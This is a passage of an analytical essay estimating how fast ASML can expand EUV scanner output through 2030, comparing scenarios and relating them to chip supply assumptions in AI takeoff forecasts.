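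### 2025 to 2028 as a natural experiment

The surge in orders at the end of 2025 came from outside ASML, so the company's response gives some idea of how fast it can expand when demand jumps. Going from 48 EUV systems in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would mean growing about 32 percent a year. OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026) also uses 48 as its base, but that figure includes four High-NA machines and the 110 includes none. For Low-NA scanners alone, going from 44 to 110 would mean growing 36 percent a year, or 40 percent if ASML adds the extra dozen it is considering for 2028.

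Growth is unusually fast mainly in 2026, when Low-NA output rises by almost half. The planned increases for 2027 and 2028 are about 30 percent each. Since the 2026 jump drew on idle capacity, 30 percent is a better guide to the annual growth ASML can sustain. It is also close to the growth of 28 percent a year between 2019 and 2022.

The wafer capacity ASML ships each year grows faster than the number of scanners. ASML plans to ship 30 percent more scanners in 2027 than in 2026. Benzinga reported that these would add about 45 percent more capacity than the 2026 scanners, because ASML is phasing out a slower model. ASML said in October that it would ship only small quantities of its 260-wafer-an-hour model in 2027. If that model entirely replaced today's 230-wafer-an-hour model in 2028, shipping another 30 percent more scanners would again add about 45 percent more capacity than the year before.

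These percentages describe new deliveries, but chip output depends on all the scanners in use. The 296 Low-NA scanners sold by the end of 2025 might average 160 wafers an hour, though this is a rough guess because the older ones are slower and chipmakers have upgraded some of them.

| Year | Scanners added | Growth in number in use | Growth in total printing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 22% | 29% |
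| 2027 | 85 | 24% | 32% |
| 2028 | 110 | 25% | 35% |

On these assumptions, total printing capacity would more than double in three years, while the number of scanners would rise by 88 percent. Upgrades to old machines would increase capacity further.

A chipmaker can expand one process much faster by moving equipment from another. TrendForce reported that TSMC expects capacity for its most advanced chips, 2 nm and a successor called A16, to grow 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. The rate is high partly because 2 nm production is new, and it does not represent growth across all advanced chips.

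### Is 30 percent a year a minimum or a maximum?

There are good reasons to think ASML could grow faster. It based its plans on customer demand while it was still worried about another slump, and it hadn't tried to work out the most it could build regardless of cost.

Caution also compounds along the supply chain. Patel argued that AI companies know how much computing power they need, Nvidia prepares for somewhat less, and firms further down the chain prepare for even less because they don't believe the forecasts. If each of four successive companies prepares for 10 percent less than its customer asks for, the last prepares for about 66 percent of the original demand. On this view, the supplier of a scanner's mirrors could be short of capacity simply because it doubted that the orders would come.

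Elon Musk has made a similar complaint about chipmakers, saying there was "a maximum rate" at which Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others were comfortable expanding, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. He was announcing his own chip factory, Terafab, so he had an interest in saying that existing firms were too slow. Earlier slumps also give chipmakers good reason to be cautious. The capacity increase ASML announced in July already allowed for Terafab, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

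The argument for a hard limit is that the machine is difficult to make. Patel divides it into four main parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the optics and the stage that moves the wafer come from Europe. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to these parts, some of them several steps removed from ASML. Patel estimates that each scanner has about 18 mirrors, so making 65 scanners a year takes about 1,200 mirrors and making 110 takes about 2,000. Zeiss makes the mirrors in small numbers with very specialised staff, probably fewer than a thousand people by Patel's guess, and can't train replacements quickly.

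His account of Zeiss is an outsider's view, but ASML's assurance about Zeiss covers only its current plans, not an output of 200 scanners a year.

ASML's response to the shortage it announced in October suggests that output has a fairly firm limit over a year or two, since the company sought extra output mainly for 2028 and later. If ASML could have built 100 scanners in 2027 by spending more money, the shortage would have given it good reason to do so.

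The same evidence is much less useful for estimating the maximum in 2030, because three or four years is long enough to train staff, build cleanrooms and expand suppliers' factories. Growth of 30 percent a year is probably close to the maximum for 2027 and 2028, but the maximum could be well above that in later years if somebody pays for capacity before the orders are certain.

### Three cases for 2030

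The cases below show how much difference faster expansion could make by 2030. All of them start with 300 scanners in use at the end of 2025, assume that chipmakers retire none, and add 65 in 2026 and 85 in 2027. They differ after that:

- **Current plan.** ASML builds 110 scanners in 2028 and then grows by 10 percent a year. It has given no figures for 2029 or 2030, so the 10 percent is a guess.
- **Crash programme.** Early in 2027, chipmakers and AI companies agree to pay for extra parts and factory space even if they later need fewer scanners. Parts take about 20 months, so ASML builds only the extra dozen in 2028, making 122. It then grows by 40 percent a year, which is faster than any steady growth so far but slower than the jump of 2026.
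- **AI speeds up production.** Output follows the crash programme until 2029. In 2030, AI systems and robots help ASML and its suppliers to double it.

| Case | Output in 2028 | Output in 2029 | Output in 2030 | In use at end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year if AI gets half the scanner time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | | | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| Current plan | 110 | 121 | 133 | about 810 | about 115 |
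| Crash programme | 122 | 171 | 239 | about 980 | about 140 |
| AI speeds up production | 122 | 171 | 342 | about 1,090 | about 155 |

The gigawatt figures use Patel's 3.5 scanners per gigawatt and his slow speed for every machine. They somewhat overstate what chipmakers could print during 2030, because scanners arrive throughout the year and take months to install.

Output in 2030 is 2.6 times as high in the fastest case as in the current plan, but the number of scanners in use is only a third higher, because most of the scanners that will print chips in 2030 are either in fabs already or in ASML's plans for the next two years. The growth rate in the crash programme also has little effect on the number in use. At 30 percent a year instead of 40, chipmakers would have about 940 scanners by the end of 2030, and at 50 percent about 1,030.

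For forecasts of AI chip production in 2030, ASML's maximum output therefore matters less than AI's share of scanner time and the speed of each machine. If AI got 80 percent of scanner time instead of half, the current plan would support about 185 gigawatts a year, more than the fastest case would support with AI at half. Maximum output matters more after 2030, when scanners built during an expansion would make up most of the total.

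### Could a crash programme work?

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 scanners needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. The crash programme would produce 106 more scanners in 2030 than the current plan. At €235 million each, they would cost about €25 billion, a little over half the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. AI companies expecting to build dozens of gigawatts a year could pay for all 106 and leave them unused without adding much to their total costs.

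Buyers could remove the main reason for ASML's caution in 2020 and 2024 by covering the loss from idle capacity. ASML and its suppliers could then keep expanding through a weak year.

The physical requirements are harder to meet. Even if ASML builds each scanner in 15 or 16 weeks, it would need about 71 in its cleanrooms at once to make 239 a year, compared with 33 to make 110. The first phase of the Eindhoven campus, due in 2029, would have to supply much of that space. The scanners would also need about 4,300 mirrors a year, more than three times as many as in 2026.

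Chipmakers would need new fabs to house the scanners. A typical TSMC fab module holds four to eight, so 239 scanners would fill 30 to 60 new modules in a single year. TrendForce reported that TSMC planned nine phases of construction in 2026, some of them for packaging. Memory makers and Intel would take some of the scanners, but the industry would still have to build fabs several times faster than it does now. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says three to five. Chipmakers would have to start most of this construction by about 2027.

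Production of other equipment would also have to rise. Only about 20 of the 70 or so exposures on a 3 nm wafer use EUV, and DUV scanners print the rest. ASML's plans imply about 170 DUV immersion scanners in 2027 and 220 in 2028, up from 130 in 2026, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. Rapidly expanding EUV production alone would leave chipmakers short of DUV scanners.

The 239 figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what ASML might build if everyone else expanded too. ASML may also be building more High-NA machines by then, since it said in October that Samsung would start high-volume production with them in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. Building them would take up staff and cleanroom space that could otherwise go to Low-NA machines.

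### Could AI speed up the factories?

A takeoff might change how fast people can build physical things. In *The industrial explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robots build more and better robots. They expect this loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in AI software. They estimate that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, and a new robot takes much longer to build than a new version of an AI model.

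*The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace many of them. At ASML, AI might help newly trained technicians align a mirror or trace a fault, tasks that now take years of experience. If a shortage of specialists limits output, that could help within a year or two. If the limit is polishing machines or coating chambers, ASML's suppliers would still have to build more of them.

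*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical. It argues that even human-level AI working through humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 percent within two or three years. One reason is that engineers have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why chips fail, however well they can analyse the results. If AI raised the crash programme's growth rate in 2030 by a quarter, from 40 to 50 percent, ASML would build about 257 scanners that year, compared with 342 if output doubled.

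In the crash programme, doubling ASML's output in 2030 adds only about 100 scanners to the 980 already in use. If AI helped chipmakers get 20 percent more good wafers from every scanner, the gain would equal almost 200 machines. Chipmakers could do some of this without waiting for ASML, by scheduling maintenance better or finding defects sooner. AI may therefore raise chip output inside existing fabs before it raises scanner production much.

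### What do takeoff forecasts assume?

Writers on takeoff mostly reason about chips or the economy as a whole, and few start from scanner shipments. The LessWrong post does cite ASML's output, but it mistakenly gives about 65 EUV machines a quarter, which is roughly the Low-NA total for all of 2026. Correcting the error cuts the output figure to about a quarter of what the post states, which strengthens its argument by making equipment look scarcer.

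The research group Epoch AI, which has the most detailed data on AI chips, estimates the supply of advanced wafers from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, which avoids having to interpret scanner counts. Its collection of data and research, *AI chips*, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Scanner growth can explain only a small part of the 2.5-fold annual trend. If total printing capacity grows by about 1.3 times a year, the other factor of 1.9 has to come from better chips and from AI's growing share of wafers. AI's share was 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025, so it could grow at most about eightfold. Forecasters who extend the trend far beyond the next few years therefore need faster growth in scanners or in chip performance to make up for the slowing growth in AI's share.

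The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar assumption. In its 2025 compute forecast, it projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year through 2027, from both more chips and better ones. Over such a short period, reallocating wafers to AI chips could cover much of the growth, so the forecast didn't depend heavily on how many scanners ASML could build.

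The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that chip production limits are significant but unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. By then, it finds, developers could train a model using 100,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, ten times more than current trends require. These findings are about the largest individual models, which one company can keep making bigger by taking a larger share of the world's chips, even if total production grows slowly, but companies can't all do this at once.

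The argument that more money would raise EUV output is more convincing for 2030 and later than for the years before. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that a chip costing $2 an hour to run could do work worth $20 or even $200. It argues that chip production would then attract trillions of dollars and the help of hundreds of millions of AI workers. That incentive would be enormous, but ASML responded to the orders of 2026 with plans for 2027 and 2028, and more money would not have produced trained staff or finished mirrors in the meantime.

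### Ways round the limit

Chipmakers can get more output from scanners they already have. ASML's income from servicing and upgrading installed machines was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, and it expected €3.7 billion in the fourth. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reported that the 330-wafer-an-hour scanners planned for the early 2030s depend largely on a stronger light source, which ASML has demonstrated at 1,000 watts. Most older machines won't reach that speed, but raising the average speed of 800 scanners by a tenth would increase output as much as adding 80 scanners.

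Older fabs are a less certain option. Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips on 7 nm processes, which can use DUV multi-patterning instead of EUV. He said that on one common type of calculation, Nvidia's much newer B100 is only about three times as fast as its 7 nm A100, and that part of the difference comes from better design. If modern designs lost only half their performance on old processes, old fabs could add a lot of computing power.

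Patel replied that AI models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. Smaller transistors put more computing power on each chip, so less data has to move between chips. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran some models about 20 times faster than its earlier Hopper chips, far more than the difference in their raw speeds.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Hopper and Blackwell use closely related versions of the same TSMC process. The 20-fold gap shows how much design and networking matter, and engineers could apply some of the same improvements in those areas to 7 nm chips. Patel accepted that chipmakers might turn to older processes if computing power became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. Computing power probably would become that valuable under takeoff-level demand. Fabs already making 7 nm chips could switch to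 AI chips faster than anyone could build a new fab, though the AI chips would still need memory, and the newest memory is made with EUV.

AI companies can also do more with each chip. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer systems have better memory and faster connections between chips. Better algorithms help too. Patel says an H100 chip can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with the much weaker GPT-4, because the newer model uses less computation for each word.

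AI could keep improving even if scanner output reached its maximum. In a takeoff, AI systems might improve algorithms within weeks, and these improvements would work on every chip already installed. More efficient AI could also make each chip more valuable, which might increase chipmakers' demand for scanners.
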